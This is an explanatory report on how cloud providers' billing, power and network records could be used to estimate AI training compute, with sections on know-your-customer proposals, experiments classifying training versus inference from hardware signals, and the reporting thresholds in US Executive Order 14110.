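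Some chip readings travel instead through the server's management controller, which has its own network connection and does not depend on the customer's operating system. Nvidia's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that uses this connection on Nvidia's own servers to collect power readings and some performance data. Lenovo's *GET*, a reference page for server administrators, documents a power reading for each GPU on some Lenovo servers. Power is a rougher measure of computing work than a count of operations. Heim and colleagues note that a chip uses much more power when working than when idle, but that its power use does not rise in proportion to the work.

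The same connection lets Nvidia's software set power limits on individual GPUs. A provider could in principle use these limits to slow a customer's chips without taking them away, though the limits would apply to everything the customer ran on them.

A power reading can be trusted only if the customer cannot tamper with the device that reports it. Nvidia's Infra Controller blocks access to the management controller from inside the server and over the network. Oracle locks down parts of the hardware electrically, but lets customers update some firmware because they have asked to. A meter on the power supply outside the server avoids the problem but does not show which chip used the electricity. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that Grid'5000, a French research network, aligns readings from external power meters with readings taken inside its machines. A cloud provider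 could use such a comparison to check whether a customer's own figures were plausible.

A little content reaches the provider even under Nvidia's strict design. The Infra Controller keeps a log of each server's console, the text channel on which an operating system prints its messages. The customer decides what to print there, so the provider can't rely on the log to monitor a customer who wants to hide their activity.

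### Bills by the second and by the month

Billing records are less detailed for some customers than for others. Heim and colleagues describe two common arrangements. A customer can rent machines on demand, and the provider bills in units of time ranging from a second to an hour. Or it can reserve machines for days or months, usually at a lower price, paying for them even if they sit unused. The largest AI developers may also lease whole clusters for years. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing use, so the two bills below are illustrations based on these units of time.

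A small company rents one server with eight H800 accelerators on demand, fine-tunes a model for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and shuts the server down. At peak speed, the chips could perform at most 9.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. The bill also roughly shows when the company was working, because paying for idle time gives it a reason to shut the server down as soon as the job is done.

A frontier developer leases 20,000 of the same accelerators for several years at a fixed monthly price. The bill for a 30-day month might be a single line. At peak speed the chips could have performed 5.1 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at the 15 to 35 per cent utilisation Epoch AI gives for pre-training, the total would be between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25. The line could represent a complete training run above the EU's threshold but, like any record of allocation, it could equally represent other work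 or idle chips. Because the developer has already committed to the price, it gains nothing by returning machines between jobs, so the bill has no start and stop times from which to guess how the chips were used.

The provider's other records of a long lease may be nearly as coarse. Each server keeps the same customer identifier throughout the lease unless the provider replaces a faulty machine or the customer changes its order. Nvidia's Infra Controller does not set up schedulers such as Slurm or Kubernetes, so the customer installs its own. The customer then holds the kind of job-by-job records that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba used to study their internal clusters, and the provider has no copy.

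Power and network readings could fill in some of the detail, if the provider keeps them. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* warns that monitoring 100,000 GPUs produces terabytes of data a day, enough to strain the systems that store it. Operators need detailed readings to find current faults, but have little business reason to keep them for a year. An investigator looking into a training run long afterwards might find only daily averages. A law that relied on such readings would have to specify which ones to keep, how often to take them and how long to store them.

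A long lease makes it easier for a regulator to identify which customers could carry out a frontier training run. The regulator needs only the number and type of chips and the length of the contract, all of which should be in the lease before the first machine starts.

### What providers promise not to see

Providers back their technical barriers with commitments of varying strength. Ordinary terms of service have exceptions, such as legal orders. In slides for a security conference, AWS (2026) says that it has also written Nitro's restrictions on staff access into its service terms, which makes them legally binding. AWS also says that NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims. The rest of the evidence comes from AWS itself, including mathematical proofs it has since produced about the code that isolates virtual machines from one another.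 AWS acknowledges that these proofs assume the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

Isolation between tenants is never perfect, and researchers have found both leaks between tenants and flaws in how their use is metered. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adds that virtualisation can make it hard to attribute computation to a particular customer. Separate hardware paths and whole-server rental reduce what tenants share. Public clouds also restrict access to detailed hardware readings such as power consumption, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, because such readings can reveal something about the work on the machine. If a provider reported a customer based on power readings, the customer might therefore have no independent measurements to dispute them with.

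Detailed readings also make it harder to separate metering from inspection. Some chip counters distinguish operations by numerical precision, which would help to tell AI work from scientific computing. Heim and colleagues describe collecting these readings for an individual customer as unusual, and say providers should explain in their terms of service how they gather and use them. A customer who accepted metering for accurate billing has not necessarily agreed to let the provider work out what it is doing. A company leasing a whole cluster is also in a strong position to refuse such readings, since the provider would not want to lose its business.

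The technical barriers limit governments as well. A court can order a provider to hand over its records of chips, hours, power and traffic. If AWS's account of Nitro is accurate, AWS could not hand over the contents of a customer's memory, because it has no means of reading them and would have to redesign the system to get one. Trusted execution environments, which shield part of a chip even from its owner, extend the same protection. Providers can therefore report largely quantities, and an investigator who wanted to know what a customer had trained would have to ask the customer.

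## The 2023–2024 proposal to count training compute from providers' records

Two papers proposed using these quantities to oversee AI developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Egan and Heim urged the US government to make providers identify any customer that rents enough compute to train a frontier model. Heim, Egan and other colleagues expanded the plan the following year. They examined what else a provider could do for a regulator and how it could estimate the number of operations a customer had performed, which they call compute accounting.

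### Checks on customers above a threshold

The 2023 proposal is modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for US banks, which must establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it, look harder at risky customers, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim would apply similar checks to cloud computing, but only above a compute threshold. They suggested starting at about the number of operations it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would face the checks, and all of them could afford to comply. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

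A customer above the threshold would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date and home address of each owner. It would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute. The provider would check these details against official registers and report any customer that fit a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

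Egan and Heim preferred this approach to a ban on Chinese customers, which US lawmakers were then considering. One reason was that a provider can shut off cloud access at any moment, whereas exported chips cannot be recalled. They also feared that a ban would push Chinese developers towards other suppliers.

The provider could apply the threshold using only its billing records. It would usually know about a large run beforehand, since an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through its sales staff. For customers who buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim propose a running count with warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer running 20,000 H800s at 34 per cent utilisation would trigger the first warning after 86 days and the second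 after 138, and would reach the threshold after 172.

A running count needs a starting date, or every long-standing customer will cross the threshold eventually. Egan and Heim predict, without supporting usage data, that there will be few borderline cases because most customers use either very little compute or far more than the threshold. The concentration of use in Google's 2019 trace is consistent with their prediction, but that trace covers ordinary processors.

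### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects the models and data on its machines from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute, which could help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks what customers have told it or the government. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws compute.

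A provider has to do more to verify a customer's claims than to store records. Suppose the law requires developers to report large training runs, and a developer says it used its chips for several small models instead. The provider would compare that statement with its own usage data for the customer and flag any inconsistency. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

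They rate the tasks within these roles very differently.

| Task | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Securing models and data | Feasible against opportunistic attackers | Current defences would not stop expert, well-funded groups |
| Keeping records | Highly feasible | Providers already do it |
| Verifying identity | Likely feasible | Needs rigorous checks on the few customers with large-scale compute |
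| Telling training from inference | Likely feasible | Applies to large-scale work |
| Counting operations | Feasible | Applies to large-scale work, by several methods |
| Verifying the training data or the model's design | Not currently possible | The provider would have to see code or data |
| Closing an account | Highly feasible | Providers already do it |
| Stopping one particular model | Not currently possible | The provider would have to see code or data |

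These ratings rest on earlier research and on the same privacy policies and six interviews as the survey of what providers collect. The interviews are decent evidence that the data exist but much weaker evidence that a provider could turn the data into an accurate count, because nobody in this work compared such a count with a developer's own figures for a real training run. Heim and colleagues have similar doubts about distinguishing training from inference, because the published accuracy figures come from more orderly conditions than those in a commercial cloud.

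### Estimating operations from chips and hours

The simpler way to count is an allocation-based estimate, which Heim and colleagues call theoretical compute:

**operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds**

The provider takes the number of chips and the time from billing records and the peak rate from the manufacturer, but it assumes the utilisation. Any error in that assumption causes a proportional error in the compute estimate. If the provider assumes 34 per cent and the customer achieves 17, the estimate is twice the true figure.

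As an example, Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. They do not give the peak rate behind this figure. The H100's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. (Dense means that the figure does not count a shortcut by which the chip skips some multiplications by zero.) Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip would perform

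9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 operations.

A training run would need about 38,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. With 60,000 chips, it would perform 1.57 × 10^26 operations in that time and pass 10^26 on the 58th day.

A lower peak rate would explain the difference. Working backwards from 60,000 chips gives

10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second,

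or about 630 teraFLOP/s, a little under two-thirds of the dense 16-bit figure. An allowance for lost time would have the same effect. If the 34 per cent described only the hours when training was going well, and the chips spent about a third of the 90 days waiting for repairs and restarts, a developer would again need about 60,000. The published figures do not settle which assumption is responsible.

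A regulation that used the formula would have to fix the peak rate for each chip and each numerical precision. Otherwise, two providers with identical billing records could report totals that differ by more than half because they chose different peak rates. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, so a provider that used the 16-bit peak could undercount the compute of a developer who trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic.

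### Estimating operations from measurements

A measurement-based estimate, which Heim and colleagues call empirical compute, uses hardware readings instead of an assumed utilisation. In one version, the provider adds up how long each chip's processing cores were active and multiplies the total by their peak rate. The result tends to be too high, as were the activity figures from Microsoft's Philly cluster.

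Performance counters that record the instructions a chip has carried out, sorted by numerical precision, measure training compute more closely. Their counts still include operations from failed runs and tests. A developer could also disguise its arithmetic with unusual number formats, which Heim and colleagues expect would moderately reduce its efficiency. They expect that distorting its power consumption would reduce efficiency more.

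Memory traffic, the data that a chip reads from and writes to its memory, gives a less direct estimate. The provider has to multiply the number of bytes by an assumed number of operations per byte, and that ratio depends heavily on the program. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations. At 16-bit precision each number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*² bytes. The chip therefore performs up to *n*/3 operations per byte, or 1,000 when *n* is 3,000 and 100 when *n* is 300. A provider that did not know the size of the matrices could be wrong by a factor of ten.

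Power readings can also be misleading, because chips use electricity to move data as well as to do arithmetic. A chip can therefore draw a lot of power while performing few operations. Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating the readings for each type of device. That should help with familiar programs, but a calibration made on one kind of work may not suit another.

Traffic between machines is probably the worst guide to the number of operations, because it depends on how the developer divides the model among chips. It is more useful for deciding which chips to include in the sum. Machines that exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks are probably working on the same job, and traffic leaving the cluster may show that machines elsewhere are also being used for it.

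Heim and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measurement. This would expose some false reports. For example, if a customer's counters showed idle chips while the power meter showed the chips drawing close to their maximum power, the provider would have good reason to ask why.

### A customer's total as an upper bound

Both methods produce a total for the customer, but a compute threshold usually applies to a single training run. Heim and colleagues point out that the total is still useful because none of the customer's individual runs on that provider's machines can exceed it.

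An allocation-based total is an upper bound only if the provider assumes 100 per cent utilisation. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take at least 13,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak. The provider can therefore rule out such a run by a customer with 10,000 chips, if the customer used 16-bit arithmetic. A customer with 25,000 chips is harder to judge. At 34 per cent utilisation it would have performed 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but at 52 per cent it would have reached 10^26. A provider that treated its best estimate as an upper bound would wrongly clear an unusually efficient developer.

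The bound is most informative for small customers, who make up the great majority. It is of little use for large ones, whose totals also include inference and experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that repeated refinement of a model could raise total use to two to four times the compute of the training run itself. A total of 3 × 10^26 operations might therefore include a training run of 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which could be below or above the threshold.

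The bound also covers only one provider, so it fails if a customer divides a run among several. Partly for this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider can then notice a customer that holds enough chips for a frontier run, even if the customer leaves before the total reaches the threshold.

### From proof of notification to suspension

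In the mildest enforcement step that Heim and colleagues describe, the provider would withhold the machines for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or, under a stricter law, obtained approval. If a customer's work later raised suspicion, the provider could slow it down or reduce the number of machines during an investigation. It could also stop supplying compute once a customer had used the amount that its approval covered. The most severe step is to suspend the customer and report it to the authorities.

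A provider can write conditions like these into its terms of service and enforce them itself. A government would need legal authority to compel a provider to do so, and in 2024 the US government had little. The executive order then in force relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs. According to Heim and colleagues, that act lets the government demand information from companies but does not provide for continuous checking. Making access conditional on proof of notification would therefore need a further rule, and probably new legislation for US customers.

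Slowing or rationing a customer's compute would also require the law to state when a developer may use compute on a given scale, which in practice means a system of licences or approvals. Heim and colleagues would add a process for appeals.

The government's power to suspend a customer's access to compute depends on the customer's nationality. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad control over dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. Rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have let the government cut off foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, but not a foreign customer whose model might become dangerous later. Egan and Heim had also proposed changing export rules so that providers would need a licence to supply compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, the US government's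 list of organisations subject to export restrictions. None of these powers would let the government suspend a US developer's access.

Egan and Heim thought a presidential order could establish their scheme. The later paper, which gives providers a larger role in enforcement, concludes that new legislation will likely be needed.

Providers would need supervision too. From 1972 until 1985, US banks widely ignored their duty to report large transactions. That year, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties on providers from the start. Heim and colleagues propose adding spot checks and perhaps a register of advanced chips, which would show a regulator how much hardware each provider has to account for.

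In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers have supplied to customers among their methods. They call this method new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Because the US export-control agency has a small budget, they would let independent auditors do much of the checking of chip exports, under an accreditation system that does not yet exist.

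### Privacy, competition and flight

Critics worry that governments could use these records to watch companies and individuals. Among several later papers on the question, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with other rules, including privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large corporations, and that European data protection law covers individuals much more strictly than companies. Under their proposal, providers would report a customer only on reasonable suspicion of a violation, instead of sending all their readings to the government.

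This answers most of the objection for chip-hours but works less well for the identity checks, since the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners are personal data however large the company is. Sending such data across borders is also difficult, because a European court has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the US government.

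The scheme might also harm competition among providers. Compliance is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that measures against financial crime cost $40.7 billion in the US in 2022. Similar costs could keep small cloud companies out of the market. Egan and Heim expect only a limited effect, as do Heim and colleagues, because the rules would apply only to providers able to support frontier training. Heim and colleagues also propose making the necessary software widely available. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft itself had called for KYC checks, but smaller rivals have fewer staff to carry them out.

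Competition law is another problem, because providers would have to compare customer lists to spot a customer who divides its work among them, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell one another. Egan and Heim want the US antitrust authorities to publish guidance on what is allowed, and note that these authorities had already accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

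Finally, customers might move to countries without such rules, taking business from US providers and making risky projects even harder to observe. Egan and Heim propose international agreement as the remedy. They would begin with diplomacy in Europe and Japan, and later create a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. They would back the diplomacy with a threat to withhold US chips from countries that refused to join.

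Heim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this remedy. Some governments may advertise light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. The threat to withhold chips could hurt the US chip industry, and it works only while the US and its partners keep their technical lead. The size of the problem is also unknown, and they call for research into how readily companies would move.

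### Later extensions and doubts

Some later proposals would give providers' counts more legal force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends using providers' reports to verify an international treaty and having providers refuse service to unlicensed developers. It acknowledges that this depends on the providers' cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny above-threshold compute to any user they had not verified, as part of a system that could pause frontier training worldwide. Regulators would inspect the providers' usage logs and system configurations.

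Other papers consider inference, which Egan and Heim deliberately left out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud providers report unauthorised customers whose inference on a model exceeds the compute used to train it by a set amount. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the work was for. The provider would also have to know which model the customer was running and how much compute was used to train it, and billing records for rented chips contain neither.

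*Beyond Training* explains that the banking model fits inference poorly because training involves a few identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. Monitoring each request would also affect ordinary users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that serious misuse would require enough inference for a cloud provider to notice.

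*Beyond Training* also reports the argument that powerful open-weight models have made control through cloud providers partly obsolete, because anyone can download them and run them on many other machines. This argument is stronger against monitoring inference than against counting training compute, since somebody still has to train each new open model. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional compute. A threshold set high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss those uses.

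## Experiments in telling training from other work without seeing the code

A provider can count a customer's operations without knowing whether they were used to train a model or run one. Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from outside signals, such as power and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged this likely feasible for large-scale work, but most experiments published by then covered small models or scientific programs on research clusters. Researchers have since tested large language models, mostly in 2026. They report high accuracy, but their tests covered single chips, single servers and simulated data centres.

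### Outside signs of a training run

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to use a very large number of accelerators, with a fairly constant rate of work, regular traffic among the chips and little contact with outside networks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list.

A training run appears on the network as one very large group of machines because its chips keep exchanging results. A chatbot can run on many small, separate groups because one user's question does not depend on another's. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a way to sort a provider's machines into jobs using only about a minute of network records and a list of which machines each customer rents. This could help the provider decide which chip-hours to add together as one run. But the method assumes that the customers are training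 language models, so it does not test what kind of job each one is.

A training run can also continue day and night at a steady pace, with little internet traffic. A public chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' activity, and every question and answer travels between the cluster and the internet. These signs would be less useful for telling training from batch inference, in which a company runs a model over a stored collection of documents, because that work can be just as steady and need just as little internet traffic.

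Training also makes a large cluster's power use rise and fall about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In each training step, the chips run the model on some data (the forward pass), work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and then update the parameters. The chips all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, which takes less power than computing. Inference involves only the forward pass. Inference servers keep adding and removing requests, so their power use usually fluctuates without a regular pattern.

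Numerical precision helps distinguish AI work from scientific computing, because AI work more often uses low-precision formats. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that precision can reliably separate training from inference, since developers have already trained large models in 8-bit formats.

### Early experiments on research clusters

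The best-known early data come from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled. About 2,900 trained image-processing networks, about 360 trained language models, and the rest trained networks for graph-structured data.

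The challenge was to identify which of 26 network architectures, or designs, a job was training from about a minute of readings. The readings covered seven signals for each GPU: how busy its processors and its memory were, how much memory was free and how much was in use, two temperatures, and power. Tang and colleagues reduced each recording to 28 numbers that describe how much each signal varied and how each pair of signals varied together. They then used a random forest, a program that learns many decision trees from labelled examples and combines their predictions. It identified the right architecture for 93 per cent of recordings from the middle of a job, but for only 82 per cent from the first minute, possibly because different programs load their data in similar ways. Heim and colleagues report that *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss and colleagues,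 2022) reached 95 per cent on data from the same cluster.

These results show that outside readings reveal a lot about a program. They don't show that a provider can tell frontier training from inference, because every labelled job was a training run. The language models were also versions of BERT, which are tiny by current standards.

Other researchers used power alone, on supercomputers that run mainly scientific programs. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, identified the programs running on a whole rack of machines from one power sensor. Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, also classified programs by their power use. Heim and colleagues describe these methods as about as accurate as the Supercloud classifiers. They question whether such accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because it has a wider mix of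 hardware, software and job sizes.

### Tests on large language models

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the distinction that matters to a regulator, between training and other work. They ran training, inference and non-AI programs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs each. The training jobs included language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the non-AI programs included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine readings from each GPU once a second, including its power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

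Their random forest correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of half-minute recordings as training or not training. It misclassified 3.06 per cent of the recordings of other work as training and missed 1.1 per cent of the training. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time on undisguised jobs. However, the readings came from the chips' own software, which customers control when they rent whole servers. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the method needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

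A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power when the parameters were updated, because this step involves more movement of data than arithmetic. A customer can disguise a training job, but doing so reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

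A provider would find it easier to put one meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach with simulated power readings, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. In their simulation, a single training run or inference service accounts for nine-tenths of the AI load. A program that follows the once-a-second rhythm in the readings as it speeds up or slows down detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of inference recordings as training.

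The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A provider that kept only daily averages could not use the method. The program detects any regular cycle in this range, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues mention batch inference and the chips' power-management systems as possible sources of false alarms.

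### When most jobs are not frontier runs

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a year, 10 of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5 per cent of frontier runs and 5 per cent of other jobs. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 frontier runs and about 500 of the other 9,990 jobs, so fewer than 1 in 50 flagged jobs would be frontier runs.

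The provider could first use its billing records to exclude every job too small to be a frontier run. If that left 100 jobs, including all 10 frontier runs, the classifier would raise only 4 or 5 false alarms. The table shows both calculations redone with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured.

| Jobs classified | Frontier runs missed | Other jobs flagged | Frontier runs found | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
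|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| The 100 largest | 5% | 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| All 10,000 | 1.1% | 3.06% | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| The 100 largest | 1.1% | 3.06% | 9.9 | 2.8 | 78% |

Filtering jobs by size improves the result far more than using the better classifier, and it relies on the provider's most reliable records. But the benefit may be smaller in practice than in this example, because the 90 other large jobs would include big inference services and large experiments, which are probably harder to distinguish from frontier training than the average job. An error rate measured on a mix of easy and hard cases could therefore be too low for these jobs.

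The measured rates also apply to half-minute recordings, and a 90-day job contains 259,200 of them. At an error rate of 3.06 per cent, an inference service would trigger nearly 8,000 false alarms in that time, so the provider would need a rule for combining the results into one verdict. If the errors were random, it could follow the majority, but some kinds of work may look like training all the time, and the majority would then be wrong.

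In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings. One version labelled every recording of prompt processing, the stage in which a language model processes a user's question, as training. The other made that mistake in 2.4 per cent of recordings. Prompt processing may resemble training because it keeps a chip's arithmetic units much busier than generating the answer does. A majority rule would not help a provider using the first version, and a customer whose service mainly processes long documents could face a false report.

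### Checking a customer's own description

Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers with frontier-scale hardware what they intend to run, then checking their answers against the readings. Kimpson tested a version of this on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters. His program learned only from recordings of declared work (processing prompts, generating text and standing idle) and flagged anything that differed from them. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of training, without having learned from any examples of training.

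The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes. The results are compatible with a rate as high as six false alarms an hour while a chip is generating text.

The customer's description also has to be complete. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the declared work, the program flagged all the prompt processing. The recordings need to cover several days too. A separate check used about four minutes from a single session as its reference, and it flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

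An alarm from this program means that the work was undeclared, whether or not it was training. The program was in an alarm state almost continuously while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. That would be acceptable under an agreement that required operators to declare everything they ran. It suits an ordinary cloud less well, because customers can change their software whenever they like, and each change could set off an alarm.

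### Reinforcement learning

Training is hardest to distinguish from inference when it uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the model generates many answers to a set of problems, which is the same computation as inference. A program then scores the answers, and the developer uses the scores to update the model.

Generating answers also takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of the time for each training step. The share depends heavily on the length of the answers, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95 per cent at 32,000 or more. *SortedRL*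 (2026) reports 70 per cent at 16,000 tokens. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports between 58 and 71 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation took 37 per cent of the time in a short first stage and 81 per cent in the main stage for a model with 8 billion parameters. For a model with 30 billion, the shares were 23 and 87 per cent. The project used 1,697 GPU-hours on the main stage and 327 on pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. It started from existing models, so the proportions would be different for a developer training one from scratch.

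These figures are mostly shares of time, and generation probably accounts for a much smaller share of the operations. Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Generating a token requires one forward pass, while training on it requires another forward pass and a backward pass, or about three times as many operations. If the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total. If it discards half the answers before training, the share rises to 40 per cent. Generation takes so long because the chips spend much of the time fetching data from memory or waiting for the longest answers to finish. A provider that applied a utilisation figure from pre-training to these chip-hours would overestimate the number of operations.

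The waiting also makes the load less steady. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, half the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99 per cent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. The cycle of steps is also much slower. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical step took 462 seconds for the smaller model and 889 for the larger, of which generation took 373 and 770 seconds. If generation is continuous within each step, a five-minute recording made at a random time would have about a 16 per cent chance of containing only generation for the smaller model and a 53 per cent chance for the larger. A five-second recording would usually contain only generation.

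The 2026 experiments provide little evidence of how well classifiers handle this pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs with the short cycle of pre-training. Continuous monitoring should help, because the model's parameters still change at every step. The developer also has to send the new parameters to the chips that generate answers, which could produce a recognisable burst of traffic every few minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest detecting changes to the parameters in a chip's memory, and estimate that such a method could be ready in less than three years.

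*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. In reinforcement learning, this is partly because the distinction depends on how the output is used. When a model solves a mathematics problem for a user, the work is inference, but if the developer uses the same solution to update the model, the work is part of training, even though the chips did exactly the same thing to produce it.

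## US attempts since 2023 to make providers report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered developers of very large models, owners of very large clusters, and cloud providers with foreign customers. The US government set out to make cloud providers report language-model training before anyone had shown that they could recognise it. Most experiments in recognising such training from outside signals date from 2026. The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order, and California's legislature passed a bill with similar duties for cluster operators, but neither the rules nor the bill took effect.

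### The thresholds in Executive Order 14110

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers and cluster owners. The developers covered were those building "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. They would have to report their training plans, their defences against theft, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

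Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second in total. The duty covered only hardware, so a cloud provider would have to declare that it owned such a cluster, but not who was renting it.

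At the H100's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster threshold comes to

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The order did not say which number format to use when measuring computing speed. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which lowers the number of chips needed to reach the reporting threshold to about 51,000. Nvidia also advertises a higher 8-bit peak that assumes the chip skips multiplications by zero, and by that measure 25,000 chips would be enough. The owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore argue that it did or did not have to report.

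The thresholds for models and clusters were also poorly matched. A cluster of 101,000 H100s running at 34 per cent utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in 34 days, but about 38,000 H100s could do the same in 90 days. A developer using the smaller cluster would have to report its model, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster, whichever of the two dense peaks was used to measure it.

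The mismatch mattered more for cloud providers. The order told the department to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined such models, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold in a single data centre. A foreign customer could pass 10^26 operations without being reported by renting 38,000 chips for three months, which kept the cluster below the threshold, or by spreading the work over two sites.

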